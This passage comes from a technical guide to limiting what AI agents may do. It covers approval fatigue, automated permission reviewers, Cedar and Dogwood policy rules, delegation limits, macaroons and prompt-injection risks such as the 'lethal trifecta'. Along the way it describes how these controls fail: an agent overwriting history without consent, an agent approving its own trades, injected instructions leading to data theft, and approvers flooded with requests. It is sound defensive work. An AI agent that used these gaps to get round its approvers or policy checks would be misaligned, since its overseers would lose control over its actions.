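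The measure is harsh on participants because someone who says yes when asked about a $12 travel insurance policy may simply want it. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short for the fatigue that Anthropic found after 50 prompts, so fewer prompts may help more over a working day. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between users' own rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

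Operators also shouldn't use a user's past approvals to decide which approval prompts to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it isn't evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

### Automated reviewers

Another reply is to give most of the decisions to a model. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and a later version starts in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works in tiers:

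1. Reading and searching files need no review.
2. Edits inside the project also run without review, because version control can undo them.
3. A separate model judges everything else, including shell commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, where hostile text could hide.
4. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

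In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests that left the target or the risk unclear. According to Yan, automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

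Besides the missing consent, another problem is that it can be unclear what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that rebuilds a program. It deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because a file in the project determines what the command does. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records the effects and passes them to a separate model. If that model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state.

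They tested it on 682 coding tasks whose obvious solution causes harm:

| Approval system | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% |

Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so 14.8% isn't the rate for Anthropic's own set-up. The result is still compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was plain in the text of the command. In a second test, the researchers hid the damage inside a tool and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the record of effects and 1.0% with it. A stricter reviewer can't achieve this if it is given only the command, because the command is the same in both tasks.

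Caper suits work that stays inside a sandbox. Nobody can take back a refund or an email once it is sent, so those actions still need a decision in advance. Caper's evaluation also didn't include attackers who detect the sandbox or spread the harm over several commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Human reviewers therefore handle far fewer cases, but the ones they get are the hardest.

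### Sampling afterwards and testing the approvers

Reversible actions can run first and be checked later. At Dayos, a reviewer reads a sample of the automated requests every two weeks. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case study doesn't show how well the sampling works.

If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one wrong action. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to read 299 actions. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but it will usually miss a single bad action. A shop should sample more heavily among larger refunds and new customers, where errors are more likely or cost more.

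Approvers need checks as well. IMDA suggests measuring how often they reject or change a request and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Both measures are ambiguous, since an excellent agent also gives its approver little to reject. The operator can instead copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a bad request that the software will never carry out. The share of these requests that approvers refuse is a direct estimate of c in the formula above.

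If that share is low, more training may not solve the problem. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the invoicing-software company Basware argues that approving something isn't the same as deciding it. Reviewers need to know why a case reached them, and to have enough time and the freedom to refuse. This is a vendor's opinion, but the tester experiment supports the point about volume.

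### Whether a person must always be involved

Two US officials took different positions on human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with narrow privileges and continuous monitoring.

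Phogat's case is strongest where an agency's decision can hurt somebody who had no say in it. If an agent wrongly flags a traveller and they miss their flight, a monitoring report the next morning comes too late. Rojas's case rests on staff time, since reviewing 1,000 actions takes 50 hours. The evidence on fatigue also supports his case, because staff who had to approve every step would probably sign off without much scrutiny.

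The two positions conflict less if a person can be "in the loop" without approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. At the Washington conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". Like operating hours, a kill switch does little against a single irreversible act, so some approvals have to remain. An agency could require a person's approval before an agent denies a benefit or detains a shipment, and let the agent sort documents under monitoring. Rojas's staff could probably keep that up, and Phogat would still have a person making the decisions that matter most.

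## How the six kinds of limit combine into one set of permitted actions

The permitted set contains every tool call that passes all the limits at a given moment. Write D, O, M, T and U for the calls that pass the limits on data, operations, money, time and users, and R for the calls that either need no approval or already have one. Then

permitted set = D ∩ O ∩ M ∩ T ∩ U ∩ R

This set contains complete calls, not tools. The refund agent may be able to refund $80 on order 5512 but not $250, although both calls use the same tool. The set also changes even when nobody edits a rule. Every refund reduces what is left of the daily $2,000, all refunds are removed from the set at 20:00, and an approval adds exactly one call.

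Software can also use the rules to decide which tools to show the model. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the company's gateway leaves any operation that the current rules would always refuse off the model's list of tools. The refund tool would stay on the list, because the rules allow some refunds.

Since the formula uses only intersections, adding a limit can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. Whether this holds in software depends on how the policy engine combines its rules, and with one natural way of writing the six limits, adding a limit can enlarge the set.

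### A cap that depends on the customer

The simplest way to store six limits is as six separate lists (tools, amounts, hours and so on), with any combination of entries allowed. This works only if no limit depends on another. Suppose the shop wants to refund gold customers up to $500 and everybody else up to $200. A list of amounts that goes up to $500 would let ordinary customers get $500 too, while ending it at $200 would take away the gold customers' higher cap.

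The refund agent has other dependencies of this kind. A $90 refund needs approval if the order has already had one for $90, and the shop may want to limit the hours for refunds but not for looking up orders. The operator therefore needs rules that can test several facts at once. In Cedar, the policy language that AWS's engine uses, the two caps could look like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
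when {
  (context.tier == "standard" && context.amount <= 200) ||
  (context.tier == "gold" && context.amount <= 500)
};
```

AWS gives a similar rule that allows a bulk discount only when a platinum customer orders at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the signed login token, as the customer's number does in the shop example, and only the order details come from the model's call.

### How Cedar combines permit and forbid rules

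Every Cedar rule is either a permit or a forbid. The engine receives a request with four parts: who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects, and a context of other facts, such as the amount. Cedar's documentation describes the decision as follows:

1. The engine tests every rule against the request. Each test gives true, false or an error.
2. If any forbid rule is true, the engine denies the request.
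3. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule is true, it allows the request.
4. If no rule is true, it denies the request.

For permit rules P₁ to Pₘ and forbid rules F₁ to Fₙ, the calls that the engine allows are

(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ) \ (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ)

*Cedar* (2024) explains that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, because testing one rule can't change anything that another rule uses. Forbid rules are also easy to check individually, because adding permit rules doesn't weaken them. A rule that forbids refunds above $200 still works if a colleague adds permits later.

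A forbid rule can block more than its author intended. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule allows refunds below $100 for gold customers, and a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every refund that the permit rule allows is also below $500, so the forbid rule blocks them all. AWS offers a tool that finds such conflicts mathematically.

Forbid rules don't override permit rules in every engine. NVIDIA's permission service also uses Cedar rules, but whether a forbid overrides a permit there depends on a priority setting, according to NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*.

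### Why six permits are weaker than one

The shop's rules read like a list of permissions, so somebody might turn each one into a permit:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.local_hour >= 8 && context.local_hour < 20 };

permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
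when { context.order_customer == context.login_customer };
```

Each rule looks correct on its own, but the engine allows any call that satisfies at least one of them. A $900 refund at 10:00 breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, so the engine allows it. A call can pass or fail the three conditions in eight combinations. The shop wants to allow only the one in which the call passes all three, but these rules allow the seven in which it passes at least one.

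The limit on operations makes this worse. Written as its own permit, it says only that the agent can use the refund tool:

`permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);`

This rule has no condition, so it allows every refund, of any amount, at any hour and on anybody's order. The other five permits then have no effect.

An operator could make this mistake by combining two examples from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. One permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up earlier. The other forbids transfers once their total reaches a set amount, and AWS tells the reader to pair it with a permit for transfers. If the operator adds an unconditional permit, the agent can transfer money to accounts it never looked up. The operator should instead pair the forbid with the first example's permit and have no other permit for transfers.

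Some designers choose this behaviour deliberately. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that make cryptocurrency payments. Each policy contains up to eight checks, including an amount limit, a time window and a list of payees, and a payment must pass all of them. If an agent has several policies, however, the payment only has to satisfy one. An owner can therefore give the agent a small allowance for one supplier and a larger one for another without the two policies conflicting. The drawback, as Wang acknowledges, is that the most permissive matching policy determines what is allowed. A broad emergency policy that somebody forgot to remove would allow payments that the stricter policies reject.

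A missing condition also widens access in AESP, which skips the payee check when the payee list is empty. An owner who deletes the last payee to stop the agent from making payments would instead allow it to pay anyone, although AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan before it clears the list.

### Two correct forms

The first correct form is a single permit that contains every condition:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
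when {
  context.order_customer == context.login_customer &&
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 200 &&
  context.committed_today + context.amount <= 2000 &&
  context.local_hour >= 8 && context.local_hour < 20 &&
  (context.refunded_on_order + context.amount <= 100
    || context.approved)
};
```

The names in this rule are simplified. The amount comes from the model's call, and the shop's software supplies everything else. Cedar evaluates each request separately, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, so it can't add up the day's refunds. The ledger still has to reserve the money after this check. The rule has no line for the data limit because a refund call returns only a confirmation. That limit belongs in the rule for looking up orders and in the query itself.

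The second form is one broad permit with a forbid for each limit:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 0 || context.amount > 200 };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refunded_on_order + context.amount > 100 }
unless { context.approved };
```

The forbid rules for the daily total, the hours and the customer follow the same pattern. The two forms permit the same calls, because removing every call that breaks a limit leaves only the calls that break none. The broad permit rule is necessary because an engine that contains only forbid rules refuses every call.

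AWS documents both permit and forbid rules for limiting refunds. *Understanding Cedar policies* puts a user's name and a refund cap in one permit, and AWS's instructions for creating a policy use a forbid for refunds above 1,000. A rule can easily differ from its description. In the first example, the text allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

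The two forms behave differently when a fact is missing, because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, including a freeze when the time is missing. Suppose the shop's software adds `approved` to the context only after somebody approves a refund. If a $150 refund hasn't been approved, Cedar skips the single permit in the first form and denies the refund. In the second form, it skips the forbid, so the broad permit allows the refund.

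One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) demonstrates the same fault with a missing network field. One remedy it gives is to test that the field exists before using it:

`unless { context has approved && context.approved }`

A schema, which lists the fields that a request can contain, would let Cedar warn about the problem before the rule goes live. The application can also refuse any call whose decision came with an error. Cedar's developers considered making the engine do this, but then a fault in the 101st rule could block everything that the first hundred allowed. That worry is reasonable for a website with many users, but a shop would probably rather have its refund agent stop for an hour than pay refunds unchecked.

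The single permit gives less protection against permits added later. A colleague might add a permit for refunds on a recalled kettle and forget to repeat the cap, and the agent could then refund $900. A separate forbid on refunds above $200 would still block that refund. The best arrangement for the shop is therefore a permit with all the conditions, plus forbids for the limits that no future permit should exceed. To raise the cap, somebody has to change it in both the permit and the forbid, and if they forget one, the lower cap stays in force.

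### Five calls by the refund agent

The table applies the shop's rules to five proposed refunds. In every row but the last, the agent has already committed $400 that day. None of the orders has had an earlier refund, and all five proposed refunds pass the limits on data and operations.

| Proposed refund | At most $200 | Day's total at most $2,000 | 08:00 to 20:00 | Customer's own order | No approval needed | Result |
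|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 at 10:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| $150 at 10:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Waits for approval |
| $80 at 22:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| $90 at 10:00 on another customer's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Denied |
| $90 at 10:00, with $1,950 already committed | Yes | No ($2,040) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Denied |

Each of the three denied refunds fails only one limit, so a system that allowed any call passing most of the limits would pay all three. If passing any one of the six limits were enough, the system would pay all five refunds.

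Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the shop's software has to work out which denied calls should wait for approval. It can check a call with `approved` set to false and, if Cedar denies it, check again with `approved` set to true. If the second answer is "allow", only the approval is missing, and the software must send the call to a staff member instead of making the payment. If both answers are "deny", approval wouldn't help, so the software doesn't need to ask anyone.

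### Which refusals an approval should lift

The shop designed the $100 threshold so that an approval can lift it. It is less clear whether an approval should also lift the other refusals, because that depends on what each limit is for.

The shop has operating hours so that staff are there to notice a fault. A supervisor who approves an $80 refund at 22:00 is there to notice a fault in that refund, so the shop could reasonably let her lift the time limit. But waiting until 08:00 would do little harm and would avoid the extra rule.

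When customer 311 asks for a refund on customer 208's order, approval can't make up for customer 311's lack of a claim to the refund. The order may well deserve one, and the delivery record may support it, but customer 208 should log in and request it. An approval screen that shows only the order and the parcel would make customer 311's request look valid.

The daily cap is the hardest case. A busy shop could reach $2,000 by mid-afternoon with honest claims, and a staff member could easily confirm that the next $90 is due. But the cap also limits the damage from careless approvals. If approvers can lift it, 20 careless approvals of $200 cost the shop $4,000. It would be safer for a manager to raise the day's cap to, say, $2,500 than to let approvers exceed it one refund at a time. For a $250 refund, a staff member can pay the customer from their own account without changing the agent's cap.

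AESP takes the opposite approach and sends every payment that fails a check to the owner. This makes sense for a personal wallet, since the owner set the limits and can change them. But an attacker who controls the agent can then turn forbidden payments into approval requests. Wang gives an example in which the owner receives 50 requests in 30 minutes and may start approving them without looking, and notes that AESP doesn't yet limit how fast requests can arrive.

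Lifting one limit must leave the others in force. According to AWS, an exception in a forbid rule only stops that rule from applying and doesn't grant permission. The time limit would therefore still block an approved $150 refund at 22:00. Some forbid rules should have no exceptions. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown that blocks every call through the gateway, whatever the permits allow. NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* has a similar rule with an exception for a "breakglass" user, who has emergency access. This exception is useful when staff must repair a system during a shutdown, but the agent's own account must never qualify for it.

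### Narrowing when an agent delegates

A sub-agent that takes over part of an agent's work needs a permitted set of its own, and it shouldn't be able to do anything that its parent can't:

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ budget(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

Suppose the refund agent hands parcel tracking to a sub-agent at 10:00. The refund agent can look up orders, draft replies and issue refunds until 20:00. The sub-agent might be allowed only to check the delivery status of order 5512 for ten minutes, with no permission to spend money.

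*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to purpose, data labels, operations, recipients and the number of further delegations. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts can send results to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatting agent that sends results only to the user. If the summarising agent tries to add an outside web address as a recipient, the system rejects the delegation before the formatting agent's model proposes anything.

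*Bounded Agents* (2026) instead sets the child's scope to the overlap between the parent's scope and the child's role. If the tracking agent's role includes cancelling deliveries but its parent, the refund agent, can't cancel them, the tracking agent can't either. Rejecting the request is easier to debug because the mistake shows up immediately. With an overlap, the child may start work without a tool it needs, and the mistake shows up only later.

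The child's authority should also end when the parent's does. *AgentCap* (2026) checks the whole chain of delegations each time it verifies authority, from the last agent back to the policy engine, and accepts it only if no link has been revoked. It never reuses an earlier result. Withdrawing the refund agent's authority therefore also stops the tracking agent, even if nobody remembers that the tracking agent exists.

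Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014), let an agent narrow a credential without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon is a credential with a list of conditions, called caveats. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. For the tracking agent it would work like this:

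1. The order service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), and gives it to the refund agent.
2. The refund agent adds the caveat "order 5512 only" and replaces the code with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1).
3. It adds "expires at 10:10" and replaces the code with s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2). It passes the result to the tracking agent.
4. The tracking agent sends the macaroon with its request. The order service knows K, so it recomputes the codes in order, compares the last one with s₂ and checks every caveat.

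The tracking agent can add caveats, but it can't remove the expiry time, because it would need s₁ and has only s₂. Adding "expires at 23:00" wouldn't postpone the expiry either, because the effective expiry is the earliest of the original time and any added ones (Madden, 2024).

Narrowing alone doesn't give an agent least privilege. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that a macaroon stops an agent from gaining privileges but can't determine which ones the user's request calls for. If a refund agent adds no caveats, it passes on all its privileges, and the macaroon it passes on is still valid. Somebody has to write down what each kind of sub-agent needs, or trust a model to infer it. Anyone holding a macaroon can also use it, so a stolen one works until it expires unless a caveat ties it to a particular agent. Madden adds that macaroons have no official standard, which makes them a harder choice for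 an operator whose tools come from several companies.

### Three sub-agents with $300 each

A purchasing agent has a $500 budget and starts three sub-agents, each with a $300 budget. Each delegation satisfies the narrowing rule because $300 is less than $500, but together the sub-agents can spend $900.

The rule works for permissions and expiry times because one agent's use of them doesn't leave less for the others. For example, three agents can all read the same order until 10:10. Money is different because a dollar that one agent spends is no longer available to the others. The same applies to any allowance of emails or tool calls.

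A budget written into a credential therefore doesn't limit total spending across agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a system called AIP, in which the budget can only fall from one token to the next. That budget is a ceiling for each token, and other software has to track the agents' combined spending. Macaroons have the same problem, because the refund agent could make three copies with the same $300 caveat and the order service would accept each one.

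The missing condition is a sum:

parent's spending + parent's reserved payments + budgets of all active children ≤ parent's budget

If the purchasing agent has spent nothing, the first sub-agent can have $300, which leaves $200. The ledger then rejects the second request for $300, and the parent has to ask for less. AESP similarly reserves each sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget. It also deducts the sub-agent's spending from the parent's budget, so all the agents together stay within the first agent's limits.

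Reserving money in advance can leave it idle. If the first sub-agent needs only $40, the other $260 is unavailable until the ledger releases it. Alternatively, each sub-agent can draw on the shared $500 up to a $300 ceiling, with the ledger checking both the ceiling and the shared balance before every payment. This leaves less money idle, but one faulty sub-agent can take $300 and leave $200 for the other two. The agents also can't pay while the ledger is unreachable. For short tasks the shared balance is usually the better choice, since a sub-agent that runs out can report back to its parent.

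An operator should check where the software keeps the running total of payments. AWS's engine can add up an agent's payments within a session but, according to AWS, not across sessions. If three sub-agents run in separate sessions, each starts from zero. AWS also warns that the caller supplies the session identifier and can reset a count by starting a new session. A limit that has to hold across all the agents should therefore be kept in the payment ledger.

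### Limits that fail together

Limits of different kinds can back each other up. Wang describes an attacker who queues payments to run when the agent's operating hours begin. The time limit doesn't block those payments, but the daily budget still caps the loss. In the shop, the $2,000 total would limit the damage if a programming error turned off the $200 cap.

Combining two limits works only if they don't fail for the same reason. In a hypothetical refund system, suppose each of two checks misses 1% of bad refunds, independently of the other. Together they miss 0.01%. Now suppose both checks run in one gateway, and 0.5% of bad refunds bypass it. They now miss at least 0.5%, about fifty times as many, and adding more checks to the gateway can't bring the rate below 0.5%. The same calculation applies to any shared fault.

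| Fault | Limits that fail | Limits that still work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code finds the payment key | All refund limits in the gateway | Caps at the payment service |
| Somebody leaves the gateway in test mode | All limits in the gateway | Caps at the payment service, permissions in the database |
| The login accepts the wrong person | Users, and the choice of which orders the agent can read | Money, time, approval |
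| The ledger always reports zero | The daily total, and approval for split refunds | The $200 cap, time, users |
| The clock is wrong | Operating hours, expiry times, the daily total | The $200 cap, users |

AWS describes its gateway as a "single checkpoint" that the model can't circumvent, although it also says that enforcement covers the traffic routed through the gateway. According to AWS's *PolicyEngine*, each gateway has at most one policy engine, which can run in a log-only mode for testing. In that mode it records its decisions without blocking calls, so one wrong setting turns off every limit. AESP has a similar weakness, since Wang states that the protocol's guarantee is void if the agent can directly reach the software that signs payments.

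A single gateway is still worth using because staff can read all the rules in one place and an auditor needs only one log. Splitting six limits among six services would make mistakes more likely and harder to find. The shop should keep the full set of rules in the gateway and repeat a few of them elsewhere, starting with those that prevent the largest losses. For example, the payment service can enforce its own daily cap and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The shop can also block the database account from reading card numbers and set the payment credential to stop working at 20:00.

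Copies of the same limit should use different data sources where possible. A second daily cap on refunds adds little protection if it relies on the same faulty ledger as the first, so the payment service should keep its own count of the refunds it has sent.

### What the six kinds leave out

Operators can add any number of conditions to the formula for the permitted set. But someone working through a checklist of six may not think of others, and at least four are easy to miss.

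**Network location** is where a call comes from. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only inside the company's network. The shop's payment service could likewise accept calls only from the shop's own servers, so a thief who copied the payment key couldn't use it elsewhere. This doesn't help if an attacker redirects the agent itself, because its calls still come from the shop's servers. AWS can restrict access by network through a separate kind of policy, so someone who reads only the gateway's Cedar rules won't see the whole permitted set.

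Recipients appear under several of the six headings. The money limit covers who can receive a payment, the data limit can cover who receives a document, and an operation limit can check the address on an email. Because the rules are spread out, it is easy to miss a way of sending information, such as a calendar invitation with a confidential note in it. DelegateGuard makes recipients a separate category. That would suit an agent that sends many kinds of message, but the refund agent writes only to the customer in the conversation and hardly needs it.

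**Volume** matters even when each action is free and harmless. Without a limit on it, an agent that is allowed to look up orders could look up 50,000 of them, and one that is allowed to send apologies could send the same customer 300. The formula for a cumulative money limit also works for counts if it adds up emails or records instead of dollars. *Bounded Agents* includes a ceiling on irreversible effects, which would cover sent emails as well as payments.

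**Delegation depth** is the number of times work can be passed from one agent to another in a chain. DelegateGuard gives every child a lower number than its parent and refuses any delegation at zero, while AESP allows five levels by default. A depth limit keeps the chain of responsibility short enough to follow, but it doesn't limit how many agents there are. If every agent starts three others, the five levels below the first agent contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sub-agents. The operator therefore also needs a cap on the total number of sub-agents across all levels.

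## Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a company's assistant can read confidential files and email people outside the company. It reads a draft contract to answer a lawyer's question, and it emails a supplier about a delivery date. The company also wants a rule that the assistant must not email anyone outside once it has read a confidential file. The assistant can still break this rule even if every limit described so far is working, because reading the file and sending the email are both permitted.

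Two $90 refunds that avoid a $100 approval threshold are a simple case of the same problem. A running total catches the refunds because both are in dollars, but a file and an email have no common unit to total.

### Why a check on one call can't express the rule

A check that considers one call at a time is a function of that call:

decision = f(call)

On Monday, the assistant emails a supplier to confirm a delivery for Friday, having read nothing confidential. On Tuesday, it reads a restructuring plan and then proposes the same email. The company wants to allow Monday's email but block Tuesday's, because it doesn't trust any filter to spot a secret hidden in ordinary wording. But the two calls are identical, so a guardrail that looks only at the call itself must either allow both or block both.

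The check also needs the list of earlier calls in the session, in order:

decision = f(history, call)

The order matters because an email sent before the assistant opened the file can't contain anything from it. Labels that travel with data, as in FIDES, can also supply the missing fact. They are more precise because they follow the file's contents, but every tool has to preserve them. A history needs only the list of calls, which a gateway already receives.

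### Taking away one of three abilities

An operator can avoid keeping a history by never giving one agent the whole dangerous combination. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. If the agent lacks any of the three, the theft fails, however badly the model behaves.

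Meta published a similar rule in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, with human approval or another reliable check. Meta's rule covers more than theft, because its last property includes changes such as deleting a file. Willison objected that even two properties can be too many. An agent that can read web pages and make changes, but has no access to private data, might still follow a hidden instruction to delete a public website.

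Both rules are easy to apply, since an operator can check them against a list of tools before the agent runs. But many useful agents need all three abilities. An inbox is both private and full of text from strangers, so an email assistant under the trifecta rule could read messages but never answer anyone outside. The rules also don't cover accidental mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted files can still attach the wrong one to an email.

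Counting abilities also ignores how narrow each one is. The refund agent has the whole trifecta because it reads notes that customers write, reads order records and replies to customers. But it can open only the logged-in customer's orders and reply only to that customer, so a customer who takes over the model can make it reveal little except their own data. Removing the replies would add little protection against data theft, and the agent would no longer be useful.

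### Rules over a session's history

A rule that depends on history lets the assistant keep both abilities and blocks only the harmful order. AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for such rules, in August 2026. It extends Cedar, so a permit still has to apply and a forbid still overrides it. The company's rule could look like this, with shortened names:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"send_external_email", resource)
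when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"read_confidential_file"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The phrase `formerly within 24h` is true if a matching event occurred in the session during the past 24 hours. According to AWS, the engine can record three kinds of event for each tool: an authorised request, a response from a successful call, and an error, which includes a refused call. The rule above matches requests, so the block begins as soon as the assistant asks for the file. The company also needs a permit for the email tool.

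Dogwood can also count events, add up an argument's values across them, and test whether one event has occurred since another. Operators can use these functions to require a fixed order of steps or a waiting period between payments. They can also block transfers for three minutes after the engine refuses a related call, in case the refusal was a sign of an attack.

A rule that enforces a spending cap can add up requests or responses, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. InfoQ reports AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished yet. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third, but it also counts authorised transfers that later fail.

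Rules that depend on past events are harder to verify. According to InfoQ, AWS built a separate language for them because Cedar's tools for analysing rules mathematically don't work on conditions about history. An operator therefore has to test sequences of calls instead of proving that two rules never conflict. Someone also has to store the events securely, since a record of every tool call can contain confidential data. AWS's managed service stores the events, but it limits each rule to three history operators and a 24-hour window.

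### AWS's private-banking example

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies Dogwood to an invented agent that helps a bank's advisers manage their clients' investments. The agent can read client profiles and portfolios, fetch market prices, trade and rebalance. The bank's compliance team sets seven requirements, and the post gives a rule for each. In the copy on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, most of the rules don't correctly implement their requirements.

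| Requirement | What the printed rule does |
|---|---|
| Read the profile, then the portfolio, before any trade | Sets this order for rebalancing but not for trades |
| Trade only in a portfolio listed in the client's profile | Compares the profile number and ignores the portfolio number |
| Use a price at most one minute old | Requires a price at most 30 seconds old, but for any security |
| Trade at most $60,000 in a session | Adds up a cost field in price look-ups, not in trades |
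| Get one approval for each trade above $25,000 | Lets any completed trade use up the approval, even a small one |
| Don't buy a security and then sell it at a loss | Blocks this, but takes the profit figure from the agent's call |
| Stop trading after 15 minutes without the adviser | Allows trading only if the adviser has been absent for 15 minutes |

The post gives expected results for each rule but no actual test results. Testing the last rule would have exposed its fault immediately, because the agent could not have traded while the adviser was present.

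The rules also combine badly because five of them are separate permits for the same trading tool, and the engine allows a trade if any one permit applies. The approval rule permits any trade below $25,000, so the agent could make ten trades of $20,000 each, $200,000 in total, without meeting any other requirement. Even a correctly written cap of $60,000 would not stop this if it were added as another permit.

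AWS's own documentation contains better versions of the faulty rules. For the portfolio, the bank can adapt AWS's rule for transfers, which checks the account number against an earlier look-up. AWS's spending rules add up the payments themselves. Adapted to the bank, the cap becomes:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (traded: Long).
    (sum value for (value: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
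      where (formerly within 24h (
        Action::"execute_trade"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.cost: value } && tp(moment)
      ))) == traded && traded > 60000
};
```

The sum includes the trade under review. After trades of $15,000 and $22,000, a third trade of $30,000 would bring the total to $67,000, so the engine refuses it. Because this is a forbid rule, no permit can override it.

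**One approval per trade** takes more care. The printed rule accepts an approval if its `status` argument is "approved", but the caller writes the arguments, so an agent that can call the approval tool can approve its own trade. An example in AWS's overview instead checks the result that the approval tool returns, and requires the approval to name the same stock and number of shares as the sale. That example still allows an approval to be reused, so the bank would have to add a condition that no trade in that stock has completed since the approval.

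Even then, a single approval can cover two matching $30,000 trades if the agent sends both before either one completes, because the condition checks only completed trades. Checking requests instead would block every trade, because the engine includes the current request in the history and the trade would count against itself. The bank could limit each approval to one trade by marking it as used in the same step that releases the trade, as the refund gate does.

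### Forbidden combinations in *Bounded Agents*

Dogwood gives operators a language for forbidding sequences, but no method for deciding which ones to forbid. *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026 by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, offers one. The operator assigns every tool an action type, such as read, write, delete or send outside, then lists the outcomes to prevent and, for each, the smallest set of action types that produces it. The check, which runs outside the model, records the types used in the session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination.

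A forbidden combination can be a pair or a longer sequence. A forbidden pair is two types of action that can't occur in the same session, in either order. This is stricter than the company's rule, because an assistant that emails a supplier in the morning couldn't open a confidential file in the same session that afternoon. Longer combinations apply only when the actions occur in a set order, although other actions can come in between. They catch thefts carried out in stages, such as when an agent reads a confidential file, copies the text into an ordinary document and sends that document to another user inside the company. A list that forbids only the pair of reading a confidential file and sending data outside the company would miss this.

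Muruaga proves that, under certain conditions, no sequence of allowed calls can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof for pairs is short:

1. Assume that every forbidden outcome needs at least one pair of action types that is on the list.
2. Suppose an agent reached such an outcome through allowed calls. It must have used both types in a listed pair.
3. One of the two calls came later. When the check received it, the other type was already in the record.
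4. The check would therefore have refused the later call, which contradicts the assumption that it was allowed.

The proof is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in meeting its first assumption, that somebody has thought of every harmful outcome and found a pair for each. The check also has to handle calls one at a time, or two sub-agents could each pass before the other's action was recorded. The list also can't change during the session.

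Before a session starts, the operator can let the user's declared task lift the ban on a pair of actions. This is necessary if, say, a lawyer wants the assistant to email a confidential contract to a client. But for the rest of that session, the ban no longer stops an injected instruction from making the assistant send a different file, so the other limits have to.

### How well it worked

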